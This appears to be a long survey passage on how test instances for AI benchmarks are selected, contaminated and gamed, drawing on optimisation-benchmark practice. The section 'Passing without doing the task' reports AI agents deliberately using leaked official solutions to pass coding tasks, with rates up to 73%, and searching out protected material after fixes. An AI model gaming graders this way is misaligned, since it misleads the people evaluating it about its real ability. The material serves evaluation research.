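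METR's latest results, from 20 November 2026, are in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer, and some that are more open-ended. Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

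Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also tested models on tasks without known answers. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its own researchers scored them and considered none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon measured on tasks that a program can grade may therefore be much longer than one for work that needs judgement.

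*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines how METR's results would change if the human times were wrong. METR had averaged only successful human attempts, and taking failed ones into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task really takes people 2.3 times as long, horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours become 2.3, 4.6 and 9.2 hours, and each is still twice the one before. The doubling time would be wrong if the errors grew with the length of the task, for example because METR had hired better people for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

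METR's curve also depends on a more basic assumption, that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship from the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily elsewhere. So moving from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Extending the trend to tasks of a month or a year means assuming that the steady rise continues, and Johnson's 200-item lists are a reason to be careful about that.

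### Instances from real use

Companies that run AI agents have records of what the agents did, which makes it possible to build tests from real work. Min, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceDance*, used 252,557 sessions recorded over six weeks, from a coding tool and a general assistant. Most of the agents ran on ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 models. The system builds a benchmark like this:

1. A developer describes an unwanted behaviour in ordinary language, such as retrying a failed job without reading its error log.
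2. A program scans the sessions for signs of it, such as the same command appearing again after an error.
3. A cheap language model reads the matches and confirms which ones really show the behaviour.
4. The system cuts each session just before the agent's mistake and deletes the agent's private reasoning.
5. The model being tested gets the session up to that point and produces the next step. A panel of three models grades this step from 0 to 5, and an average of at least 4 is a pass.

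The system made 107 benchmarks with 4,125 instances. Human reviewers checked 100 of these, and in 84 cases both reviewers agreed that the original agent had behaved as described. Nine leading models passed 26.7% of the instances on average, ranging from 22.9% for the weakest to 33.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. Their pass rate was 67.9% when they only had to issue a correctly formed command and 8.1% when they had to check something before continuing. Two of the three graders, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, were among the nine models tested.

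These situations are real but not typical, because each is a point at which some agent went wrong. A pass rate of 26.7% therefore doesn't mean that agents mishandle three quarters of their decisions in ordinary use. The grading is also strict. Only 38.1% of the failed responses, or roughly 28% of all responses, repeated the unwanted behaviour. Most of the other failed responses avoided the mistake but still fell short of the grading guide. The scan is unlikely to pick up mistakes that leave no visible sign in the record, such as a plausible but false summary.

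### Questions that models have failed

Many developers of AI benchmarks write candidate questions, try them on current models and discard the ones that the models answer correctly. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions released in early 2025, was built this way. The University of Sydney (2026) lists some of the first scores as 2.7% for GPT-4o, 4.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 8% for o1. The filter partly caused these low scores, so they don't measure how well the models would have done on expert questions in general.

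Filtering also distorts comparisons between models. In this invented example, models A and B each answer 800 of 1,000 candidate questions correctly:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 700 | 100 |
| **A wrong** | 100 | 100 |

The developer keeps only the 200 questions that A got wrong. A scores 0% on these and B scores 50%, although the two models are equally good. If A tries again, it will probably get some right, because its answers vary between attempts. But the questions reflect A's weaknesses more than B's, so A will still tend to score lower.

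Using several models as the filter spreads the disadvantage among them but doesn't remove it. Suppose the developer keeps the 300 questions that A or B got wrong. A and B score 33% each on these. A third model, C, is just as accurate on the original questions and shares as many failures with each of A and B as they share with each other. If all three fail on 70 of the original questions, C gets 170 of the 300 right, or 57%. C looks far better than A and B only because the developer didn't use it as a filter.

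This kind of filter also keeps every question that the models answer correctly but whose answer key is wrong, because their correct answers are scored as wrong.

Humanity's First Exam applies the idea to easy questions. Kelly and colleagues tried each new question four times on five models: two from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. They kept a question only if at least one of these 20 attempts failed, and if people found the question easy and a failure surprising. This left 321 questions, and they built the final 544 questions from some of these.

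The best models score 96% to 98% on a single try, even though the questions were selected because a model had failed, because a question needed only one failure in 20 attempts to qualify. If every model had a 95% chance of getting a question right on each attempt, the question would still qualify with probability $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The filter therefore lets in many questions that models usually get right, which suits a test of consistency.

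The choice of the five models still matters. If models from one developer share weaknesses, a suite built on the failures of Google and Anthropic models may be somewhat harder for their successors than for models from other companies. The TraceDance results could have the same bias. A newer Doubao model scored 23.5%, below the average, but Kimi K3 and MiniMax-M3 did no better, so we can't tell from the scores alone whether the filter put the Doubao model at a disadvantage.

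A developer who wants to compare models fairly could filter test instances using models that will not appear in the comparison, or without using models at all.

### MIPLIB 2017

Optimisation researchers have developed more systematic ways to choose instances from a large pool. The best-known example is MIPLIB, a library of test instances for mixed-integer programming, which means finding the best values for variables under linear constraints when some of the variables must be whole numbers. Airlines solve problems of this kind when they assign crews to flights, because each flight needs a whole number of pilots.

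For the sixth edition, MIPLIB 2017, Ambros Gleixner and colleagues from universities and solver companies started with 5,721 instances. Some submitters had sent in many versions of one model, so a random sample would have contained a lot of near-duplicates. The committee proceeded roughly as follows:

1. It measured features of every instance, such as its size, the share of whole-number variables and the kinds of constraint.
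2. It ran several solvers on the instances and recorded how they did.
3. It grouped similar instances together, in several different ways.
4. It wrote the choice of instances as an optimisation problem and solved it.

In simplified form, let $x_i$ be 1 if the library includes instance $i$ and 0 if not. The problem is then to maximise

$$\sum_i x_i$$

subject to

$$l_c \le \sum_{i \in c} x_i \le u_c \quad \text{for every group } c.$$

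The lower limit $l_c$ ensures that each kind of instance appears, and the upper limit $u_c$ stops any kind from dominating. Suppose the pool has 900 scheduling instances and 30 from chemistry, and the limits for each group are 10 and 40. The library then gets 40 scheduling instances and all 30 from chemistry. Picking by hand would be very difficult because each instance belongs to several groups at once, for example by size and by type of constraint. The $x_i$ must be whole numbers, so the selection problem is itself a mixed-integer program, which the committee solved with a solver.

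The result was a collection of 1,065 instances and a smaller set of 240 for comparing solvers. For the smaller set, at least one existing solver had to be able to finish each instance within a few hours. This rule removes problems that every program fails, which is the reverse of the AI filter. It is fair to solvers slower than the best, but it has the effect Hooker warned about, leaving out the problems on which a completely new method might have its greatest advantage.

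AI developers could use the same approach with the same mathematics, but they would have to replace the features. Deciding which properties of a question matter is harder than counting variables and constraints.

### Instance space analysis

MIPLIB's committee chose from the instances people had submitted. Kate Smith-Miles and colleagues at the University of Melbourne developed instance space analysis, which also looks for missing kinds of instance. It plots each instance as a point on a map, with instances that have similar features close together.

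The researcher first measures the features of each instance and the performance of several algorithms on it, and keeps the features that are related to performance. Call the table of features $F$ and the table of results $Y$. The method looks for a matrix $A$ that turns each instance's features into two coordinates, $Z = AF$, which are its position on the map. It chooses $A$, together with two further matrices $B$ and $C$, to minimise

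$$\lVert F - BZ \rVert^2 + \lVert Y - CZ \rVert^2.$$

The first term is small if the features can be recovered from an instance's position on the map, and the second is small if performance can be recovered from it. So on a good map, difficulty and each main feature change steadily from one side to the other.

The researcher then marks the region where each algorithm does well, called its footprint. Two algorithms with the same average can have footprints in opposite corners, a difference that a ranking would not show. If the suite leaves some areas empty, the researcher can try to fill them by repeatedly making small changes to existing instances and keeping the changes that move the instances towards those areas.

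An area of the map may stay empty because no possible instance has that combination of features, or because nobody has made one. The map also depends entirely on the features. If they leave out the property that makes instances hard, easy and hard instances end up on top of each other.

For language models, a map of this kind would need numbers for properties such as how many steps of reasoning a question requires. The gaps would also be hard to fill automatically. A program can add a clause to a SAT formula and get another valid formula, but a small random change to a legal question often produces nonsense or changes the right answer.

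### Choosing prompts with a graph

SELECTOR, a 2022 framework from numerical optimisation, uses a graph method to pick varied mathematical functions for testing optimisation programs. *Consistent and Distinctive* (Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to language-model prompts by replacing the measured features of a function with an embedding of the prompt. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

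Take six questions:

1. At what temperature does this salt solution freeze?
2. At what temperature does this sugar solution freeze?
3. At what temperature does this sugar solution boil?
4. When will the two trains meet?
5. When will the two cyclists meet?
6. What does this clause in a lease mean?

Suppose the similarities, on a scale from 0 to 1, are 0.8 for questions 1 and 2, 0.9 for 2 and 3, 0.6 for 1 and 3, and 0.8 for 4 and 5. All other pairs have a similarity of 0.1.

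The method draws a dot for each question and joins two dots if their similarity is above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, it joins 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 4 to 5. It then looks for the largest set of questions in which no two are joined, called a maximum independent set. A simple way to search is to take the question with the fewest links, delete its neighbours and repeat:

- Question 6 has no links, so it goes in.
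- Question 1 has one link. It goes in, and question 2 goes out.
- Question 3 now has no links left, so it goes in.
- Question 4 goes in, and question 5 goes out.

This leaves questions 1, 3, 4 and 6. No larger set is possible, because at most two of the first three questions and one of the next two can be in it.

The example also shows that the method can fail to correct an imbalance in the original questions. Half of them were about solutions, and so are half of the selected ones. Questions 2, 4 and 6 would have been a more balanced choice, but the method picks the larger set. It also always keeps a question that resembles no other, even if the question is unusual because somebody garbled it.

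Kjorvezir and colleagues tested the approach on four benchmarks with results for 66 models. At a setting they recommend, the selected sets were 37% to 45% smaller than the originals and produced almost the same model rankings, with an average rank correlation of 0.992. When they removed about 90% of the prompts, the correlation was 0.905.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. The models' accuracy on one of the benchmarks ranged from 17% to 90%, so almost any few hundred questions would rank them in nearly the same order. The main results compare four ways of solving the graph problem but leave out the obvious alternative of picking the same number of prompts at random. Kjorvezir and colleagues also treat a changed ranking as a possible success, because removing duplicates should correct a bias in the original. If an unchanged ranking also counts as a success because it shows efficiency,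 no ranking could be evidence against the method.

The definition also conflicts with its stated aim of avoiding similar prompts, because the published formula joins two prompts when the distance between them is *above* the threshold. Taken literally, it would select a group of prompts that are all alike. In the example, it would choose only two of the questions about solutions, or only the train and cyclist questions. We can't tell from the reported results which version Kjorvezir and colleagues ran, because the selected sets grew as the threshold rose, which is consistent with both the published formula and a threshold on similarity.

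### Choosing whole benchmarks

In *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, Smola (2026) uses the scores of past models, rather than the wording of questions, to choose a few benchmarks that can predict a new model's scores on the rest. The method exploits redundancy in the scores. In the results of 5,452 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, two underlying dimensions account for 90% of the variation.

Smola recommends a method called facility location, after the problem of placing a few warehouses so that every customer has one nearby. Each benchmark gets credit for its correlation with the most similar benchmark in the selected set, and the value of a set $S$ is the total credit:

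$$F(S) = \sum_j \max_{i \in S} r_{ij},$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between benchmarks $i$ and $j$, with negative values counted as zero. The procedure adds one benchmark at a time, always the one that raises the total most. To compare it with the graph method, treat the six questions as six benchmarks and their similarities as correlations. The table shows how much each candidate would add:

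| Candidate | First pick | Second pick | Third pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | **3.0** | | |
| 3 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 2.2 | **1.6** | |
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 0.9 | **0.9** |

The procedure picks benchmark 2 first because it is close to both 1 and 3, which then add almost nothing. Benchmarks 4 and 5 tie for second, and 6 comes third, so the procedure finds the balanced choice that the graph method missed.

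A function is submodular if adding an item never helps a large set more than it helps a smaller set contained in it. $F$ is submodular, so adding the best item each time is guaranteed to reach at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the maximum value for a set of the same size. In practice the procedure gets much closer to that maximum.

Smola compared several methods for selecting benchmarks on 11 collections of scores. Facility location was never significantly worse than three simple baselines or two older methods based on information theory, and it beat each of them in about half to two thirds of the comparisons. One of the older methods does worse because it favors benchmarks that the selected set can't predict, and most of the new information such a benchmark adds is about that benchmark alone.

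However, a developer who could run only two of the six benchmarks would never run the sixth. Leaving it out matters little if the purpose is to predict most scores well, but it could be a serious mistake if the sixth is the only one that tests for a dangerous behaviour. The method also assumes that new models will have the same combinations of strengths and weaknesses as old ones. Kjorvezir and colleagues cite research which found that predictions from a subset get worse for the strongest models, which are usually the ones people most want to test.

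### What each method assumes about the population

A score on a suite is an estimate of performance on some larger population of instances, and each method implies a different one.

| Method | Implied population |
|---|---|
| Random generator | Everything the generator can produce, as often as its settings produce it |
| Human task time | Self-contained tasks with clear instructions that people can finish and METR can time |
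| Records of real use | Future situations that resemble those in which earlier agents made visible mistakes |
| Filter by model failure | Questions that certain models got wrong on a certain date |
| MIPLIB 2017 | The kinds of problem that people submitted, in proportions set by the committee |
| Instance space analysis | All possible combinations of the chosen features, including ones nobody has met in practice |
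| Graph of prompts | Distinct topics, each counted about equally however often it comes up |
| Facility location | The benchmarks already on the list, taken by models that resemble earlier ones |

The methods differ most in how they treat repetition. Suppose 60% of the requests to a company's help desk are about forgotten passwords, and a model handles 99% of these correctly and 50% of everything else. On a random sample of requests, it would score about 79%. If the developers removed near-duplicates until password requests made up a tenth of the suite, the same model would score about 55%. The company needs the first figure to estimate how many requests its staff will still have to answer. The second is more useful to an engineer who wants to know how many kinds of request the model can't handle yet.

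The company can at least count the requests its help desk receives, but nobody has a similar count of the tasks people might give to a general-purpose model. METR ran into this problem when it expanded its suite in January 2026, and concluded that updating the tasks had shown the importance of defining the distribution they come from (METR, 2026).

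## Whether test instances should be public, and how suites are gamed

Johnson advised authors to put their test instances, or the program that generates them, on the web. Later researchers can then run their own programs on the same instances, which makes the comparison more precise. When nobody else can get the instances, a problem Johnson called the lost testbed, readers can't tell whether they were unusually easy.

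Johnson admitted that publishing test instances invites abuse. Someone who wants their program to beat its competitors can tune it to the published instances without making it better at anything else. He thought this was less likely if the suite was large and varied.

AI developers face the same conflict. Wang and colleagues could look for faults in 34,285 benchmark tasks only because they had access to the tasks and their grading. But questions on the web can end up in the training data of models later tested on them.

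### Two ways to reproduce a result

Johnson distinguished two meanings of reproducibility. In the strict sense, a researcher runs the same code on the same instances and the same kind of machine, and gets the same numbers. Johnson didn't find this very informative. In other sciences, a researcher reproduces a result by repeating the experiment with different equipment and similar but distinct materials, and getting data that support the same conclusion. By this broader standard, authors usually don't need to supply their exact instances. A fresh sample is better, because it can also show that the conclusion didn't depend on the original instances.

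Suppose a paper concludes that model A is better than model B at school mathematics, after testing both on 1,000 published problems. Repeating the test on the same problems can uncover a scoring mistake, but it can't reveal whether A saw the problems in training, because A will do just as well the second time. Testing both models on 1,000 new problems, written to the same instructions, can expose this. If A's lead disappears, the original result held only for the published problems, not for school mathematics in general. Johnson's broader standard therefore favours benchmarks whose developers can keep making new questions of the same kind.

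He made an exception for horse races, where the claim is only that one program beat another on a certain suite. Other people need that suite to check the claim. Most AI leaderboards make claims of this kind. A contest can meet both needs by giving everybody the same unseen instances at once and publishing them afterwards. But companies release AI models throughout the year, and a model released after the instances are published needs a new test. Its score is comparable with older models' scores only if somebody also runs those models on the new questions.

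### Tuning and memorising

Suppose a SAT solver has ten settings with four options each. There are $4^{10}$, or about a million, combinations, so choosing the best one for a suite adds at most 20 bits of information about the suite to the solver. The solution to a single formula with 1,000 variables can take 1,000 bits. Tuning can make the solver faster on the published instances, but the settings can't store the solutions. An author could add a list of solutions to the program, but that would be fraud, and anyone who read the source code could find it.

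A large language model has billions of parameters and learns from text its developer collected largely from the web. It can store questions and answers word for word without anyone intending it, and nobody can find them by reading the parameters. Johnson's remedy is also much less effective for language models, because ten thousand varied questions are hard to tune a solver to but are a tiny amount of text for a language model to learn.

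### Measuring contamination

A developer can search its own training data for test questions. Meta's report on its Llama 2 models found that over 16% of the MMLU samples were contaminated, according to *MMBench-Live* (2026). Outsiders seldom have the training data, so they have to infer contamination from a model's behaviour. A well-known early example is GSM1k, a 2024 set of newly written problems that imitate the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K. A model that has learned the mathematics should do about as well on both sets, while one that has memorised GSM8K should do worse on the new one. However, a model could also do worse on the new problems because they are harder.

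*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses more direct evidence. It covers four base models, which have learned to continue text but have not yet been trained further to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, none of which were in the prompt. One reproduced four programming problems in their original order, including the misspelling "examble". A question counted as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including any answer options and the official answer.

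The researchers did this for 20 benchmarks, and then recalculated the models' scores with every leaked question marked wrong:

| Base model | Leaked share of HumanEval, a coding test | Average score, 20 benchmarks | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

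ERNIE falls from first place to last. Its output is hard to explain unless it had trained on the test questions, but the adjusted score is a poor estimate of its ability. On OpenBookQA, a science quiz, 85.4% of the questions leaked, and ERNIE's score dropped from 98.6% to 14.2%. Only the other 14.6% could still earn credit, so ERNIE must have answered about 97% of those correctly. On GSM8K, it got about 87% of the remaining questions right, compared with 92% of the leaked ones. The adjusted average therefore mostly reflects how many questions the model could recite. The remaining questions aren't a clean test either, because ERNIE may have seen them without reciting them perfectly. Measuring its ability would require new questions.

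The same study looked at finished models working as agents. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, and a hidden test checks that each voice stays within a certain range. The instructions don't mention any ranges, but when the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included all four ranges. Textbooks give typical vocal ranges, so the model might have guessed them. In an earlier audit that the study cites, researchers found stronger evidence. They edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, and Kimi K3.1 kept following the hidden rule.

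### Does contamination change the ranking?

If every model has memorised a benchmark to the same degree, all the scores are too high but the order is still right. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) uses existing results for 47 public models, mostly from the generation of Llama 2 and Llama 3, to compare their rankings on the original questions of four benchmarks with their rankings on reworded versions. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The correlation was 0.972 when newly generated questions replaced the reworded ones.

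To check that their method could detect contamination, they applied it to models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. One of these models fell 17 places on GSM8K when tested on the reworded problems. But the 47 public models differed greatly in size and quality, so the high correlation is less reassuring for someone choosing between two models a point or two apart.

It is also consistent with what happened to ERNIE. Contamination changes how models rank when some are much more contaminated than others, and ERNIE was far more contaminated than the other three models.

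Xiao and Cheng found that even models with no known contamination scored about 21 points lower on reworded questions from HellaSwag, a test of common sense, because the new wording made the questions harder. A drop is therefore evidence of memorisation only if it is larger than a clean model's. A model may also still benefit from what it memorised after the wording has changed.

Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, measured this benefit with invented facts. Each task offered four options, and choosing the right one required a fact that no model could work out through skill. Singh trained two copies of a model, each on a different half of the facts, so only one copy had seen the fact needed for each task. The copies that hadn't seen it were right about 25% of the time, as expected from guessing. In tests of two models on two kinds of programming task, having seen the fact raised accuracy by 3.2 to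 10.7 percentage points, or 6.3 on average. The average gain was still 6.3 points after Singh reworded the tasks, and 4.1 points after Singh changed their structure.

The size of these gains depends on the set-up, in which the models saw each fact many times in training and ability could not help them. But the gains show that comparing original questions with reworded ones can miss most of the effect. Xiao and Cheng's method likewise failed to flag any of the eight models that had trained on the reworded questions, although testing with newly generated questions did. Newly generated questions are therefore a better check than reworded ones, which again fits Johnson's broader standard.

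### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 bug reports from 12 public Python projects. OpenAI released it in August 2024 after experts removed unsuitable tasks from an earlier version, and it became standard in model announcements. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and contamination as the reasons.

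The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were to blame. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 82 of these difficult tasks (59.4%). Some hidden tests required a function name that the bug report never mentioned, and others checked for features that it didn't describe. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If a model without inside knowledge could solve none of them, it could score at most 83.6%, not much above the 80.9% already reached.

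Inside knowledge is especially valuable on tasks like these. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that wasn't in the task description. The model's reasoning included the detail that the software had added this setting around version 4.1. This was public information about a popular library, so it doesn't prove that GPT-5.2 had seen the benchmark.

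OpenAI also used GPT-5 to test what GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could recall about the tasks, and all three reproduced details of some official fixes. Claude reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini produced a task's description and solution from its identification number alone. OpenAI published examples but didn't say how many tasks each model could recall, so the effect on scores is unknown. The models may have learned the fixes from the public projects rather than the benchmark, but this makes little difference to the score because they were trained on the answers either way.

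OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which it found fewer and milder signs of memorisation.

### Hidden questions and FrontierMath

The obvious remedy for contamination is to keep the questions secret, but then outsiders can't check them for errors and have to trust whoever holds them. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, ran into both difficulties.

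In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, where earlier models had scored less than 2% (Fortune, 2025). On the same day, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, which many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and had access to their solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it would see only the problems. Epoch AI could test any company's model, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

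OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Branford and Kraft (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Trap* that the deal undermined the conditions for trustworthy benchmarking. They don't show that OpenAI broke its promise, but a company can benefit from access without training on the problems, for example by seeing which areas of mathematics come up and working on those. The 50 problems with secret solutions help, because if a model does as well on them as on the rest, leaked solutions can't explain its score. But a company with the problems could still hire mathematicians to solve them.

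Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that by June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first, with 87% on the main set and 88% on the hardest problems. A model can therefore do very well without its developer having OpenAI's access, but this doesn't settle how much the access helped o3.

The secrecy also hid many errors. Only 12 of the 350 problems were public. In the June update, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the benchmark. The ranking of models stayed much the same, but all the scores rose. For about a year and a half, people had quoted scores that were too low, and outsiders could not have found this out. But publishing the questions doesn't ensure that anyone will check them carefully. OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Verified also came a year and a half after that benchmark's release.

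Another option is to use questions that nobody has answered. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in the formal language Lean. The problems can be public because there are no solutions to leak. But each problem is a clean test only until somebody publishes a proof, because later models can learn it.

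### Renewing and disguising questions

Some benchmark developers keep replacing their questions. Singh describes LiveBench, which combines recent questions with frequent updates, and LiveCodeBench, which does the same for programming problems. The SAT Competition's rule that teams must submit new instances has a similar effect. Each update costs money, and a model that scores 72% in the autumn may be no better than one that scored 70% on different questions in the spring.

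Solver contests can also disguise old instances. The organisers of the SMT contest scramble theirs, and mathematics makes this easy. Take the formula from the first section:

(*a* or *b* or not *c*) and (not *a* or *c* or *d*) and (not *b* or not *c* or not *d*)

If we rename *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* as *q*, *r*, *p* and *s* and change the order of the clauses, we get:

(not *r* or not *p* or not *s*) and (*q* or *r* or not *p*) and (not *q* or *p* or *s*)

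The second formula has a solution exactly when the first one does. With 100 variables there are $100!$, or about $10^{158}$, ways to assign the names, so a stored copy of the original text does little to help recognise the new version. Nobody has an equally reliable way to disguise a question about contract law. The HellaSwag results and Singh's experiment show that rewording can make a question harder and still leave most of the benefit of having seen the original.

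A developer can mark a published benchmark's files with a unique string of characters so that companies can filter them out of their training data. This only works if the companies cooperate. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) mentions another idea, which is to prepare several acceptable answers to each question and put only one in the key. Suppose each of 100 questions has two correct answers, and the developer picks one at random. A model that hasn't seen the key can expect a score of at most 50%, and its chance of scoring 65% or more is about 0.2%, so a much higher score is strong evidence that the key has leaked. But good models lose half of their points by chance, which makes it harder to tell them apart.

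### Limiting repeated submissions

A hidden test gradually leaks information if people can take it repeatedly. Böhme, in *Adversarial Benchmarking*, points out that when a developer checks every change to a program against the same benchmark, the score can rise while performance on a second, hidden benchmark of the same kind stays flat or falls. This can happen even if the developer never sees the questions, because the developer keeps the changes that happen to suit them.

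Suppose a company tries ten versions of a model on 500 hidden questions, and each version would get 75% right in the long run. Chance alone makes a score vary by about 1.9 points. If the versions' mistakes were unrelated, the best of the ten would typically score about 78%. Real versions of one model share many mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller.

Companies do test several versions of a model. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* notes that OpenAI, Meta and Google can try multiple variants on chatbot arenas, which rank models by users' votes. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the results for its Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

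Organisers can limit the number of entries, as the SAT Competition does. Böhme also mentions the reusable holdout, a statistical method that limits how much each result reveals about the hidden data. Both measures give developers less feedback for improving their models. Repeated testing on the same data may also be less harmful than the theory suggests. Image researchers tested their models on the same public pictures for years, and the models ranked in largely the same order on new ones. But those researchers kept the test pictures out of their training data, and we can't assume the same for language models.

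### Passing without doing the task

AI agents can also get a good score by finding the answer during the test or by satisfying a faulty grader. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined 3,810 passing attempts on five suites. They counted a violation only if there was evidence that the agent had deliberately used a shortcut that mattered for the grade. The rates were highest on SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark that OpenAI had recommended:

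| Model | Passed tasks compared | With a confirmed violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 (24%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 (73%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 (11%) |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2 (2%) |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 104 | 71 (68%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 (0%) |

Many of the violations involved official solutions that were still accessible from the test environment. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the highest reported rate was 13%.

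The sharp fall in the newest models may not mean that they are more honest, because the test environments differed and some may have blocked access to the solutions. Luo and colleagues therefore treat the comparison as descriptive.

The 73% also exaggerates how much the shortcuts raised Fable 5's score. Fable 5 committed violations on 36 tasks. Fable 5.1 passed 24 of these, at least 20 of them without a violation, so Fable 5 might have solved many of them legitimately too. The 12 tasks that Fable 5.1 failed better indicate how many of Fable 5's passes depended on the shortcuts.

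Fixing a task can take more than one try. In one case, maintainers blocked the route an agent had used to reach the solution, and replaying the agent's actions no longer worked. But another copy of protected material remained in the environment, and an agent found it in one of seven new attempts. Luo and colleagues recommend running fresh agents on every repaired task to look for other routes and to confirm that an honest solution can still pass.

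Some unearned passes result only from grader error. In one task, an agent wrote all seven tests the user requested but put them in the wrong file, and the grader gave it full credit. Luo and colleagues count this as an unearned pass but not a violation.

Auditors have to draw this line the same way for every model. *OWE-Bench* (2026) counts an exploit attempt only if the agent's commands themselves show its purpose. A model's stated reasoning can support the finding but is never required, because requiring it would make models that reveal more of their reasoning look worse. It publishes every case it counted, along with 11 borderline cases it excluded, so that readers can apply a stricter or looser rule.

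### Can a solver cheat?

A solver looks up answers only if its author programmed it to. The nearest equivalent in Johnson's guide is a mistake some researchers made. They gave a heuristic the length of the best possible tour and stopped the clock as soon as it found a tour of that length. In practice nobody would know this length in advance and the program would have to keep searching, so the reported times were too short. As with a leaked answer, information from outside the task improved the result. But a person supplied it, and a reader could spot the problem if the paper described the procedure.

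Strict checking in SAT contests prevents a solver from getting credit for a wrong answer, unless the checker itself has a bug. A solver could still cheat by submitting a copied solution, because the checker confirms only that a solution is valid, not that the solver found it by searching. The competition relies on new instances and public source code to deal with this.

An engineer who needs to know whether a chip design is safe can use a valid proof wherever it came from, and a programmer at work who finds an existing fix for a bug is usually right to use it. But a benchmark score is meant to predict how a model will do on problems that nobody has solved yet, where there is no existing fix to find.

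## How to count effort, tuning and repeated attempts

Even an honestly reported score depends on how much work went into it. One model may solve a task in a single attempt with little compute, while another needs ten compute-heavy attempts and a harness that took weeks to tune. Algorithm researchers have long had to make comparisons like this, because many heuristics find better answers the longer they run.

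### Why running times don't reproduce

Time is the obvious measure of effort, but Johnson considered it inherently irreproducible. It depends on the machine, the compiler, the operating system and whatever else the computer is doing. Johnson, in *Comparability*, a set of slides, lists how long one implementation of a TSP heuristic took on a 10,000-city instance:

| Machine | Year | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
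| Sequent Balance | 1984 | about 3,600 |
| VAX 8550 | 1990 | 340 |
| SGI Challenge, 150 MHz | 1993 | 9.8 |
| SGI Challenge, 400 MHz | 2000 | 1.8 |
| Intel Xeon, 2.6 GHz | 2008 | 0.57 |

The newest machine was about 6,000 times as fast as the oldest. Clock speeds don't explain the differences between machines. Between 1993 and 2000, the clock became 2.7 times as fast and the program 5.4 times as fast. Between 2000 and 2008, the clock became 6.5 times as fast, but the program became only 3.2 times as fast.

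Time limits can make the quality of the answers irreproducible too. Many authors give every heuristic an hour and compare the results, which seems fair. In this invented example, two heuristics each take a million steps an hour on the author's machine. The table shows how much longer their best tours are than the shortest possible one:

| Steps | Heuristic X | Heuristic Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5% | 8% |
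| 10 million | 4% | 3% |

X wins after an hour. On a machine ten times as fast, an hour is enough for 10 million steps, and Y wins.

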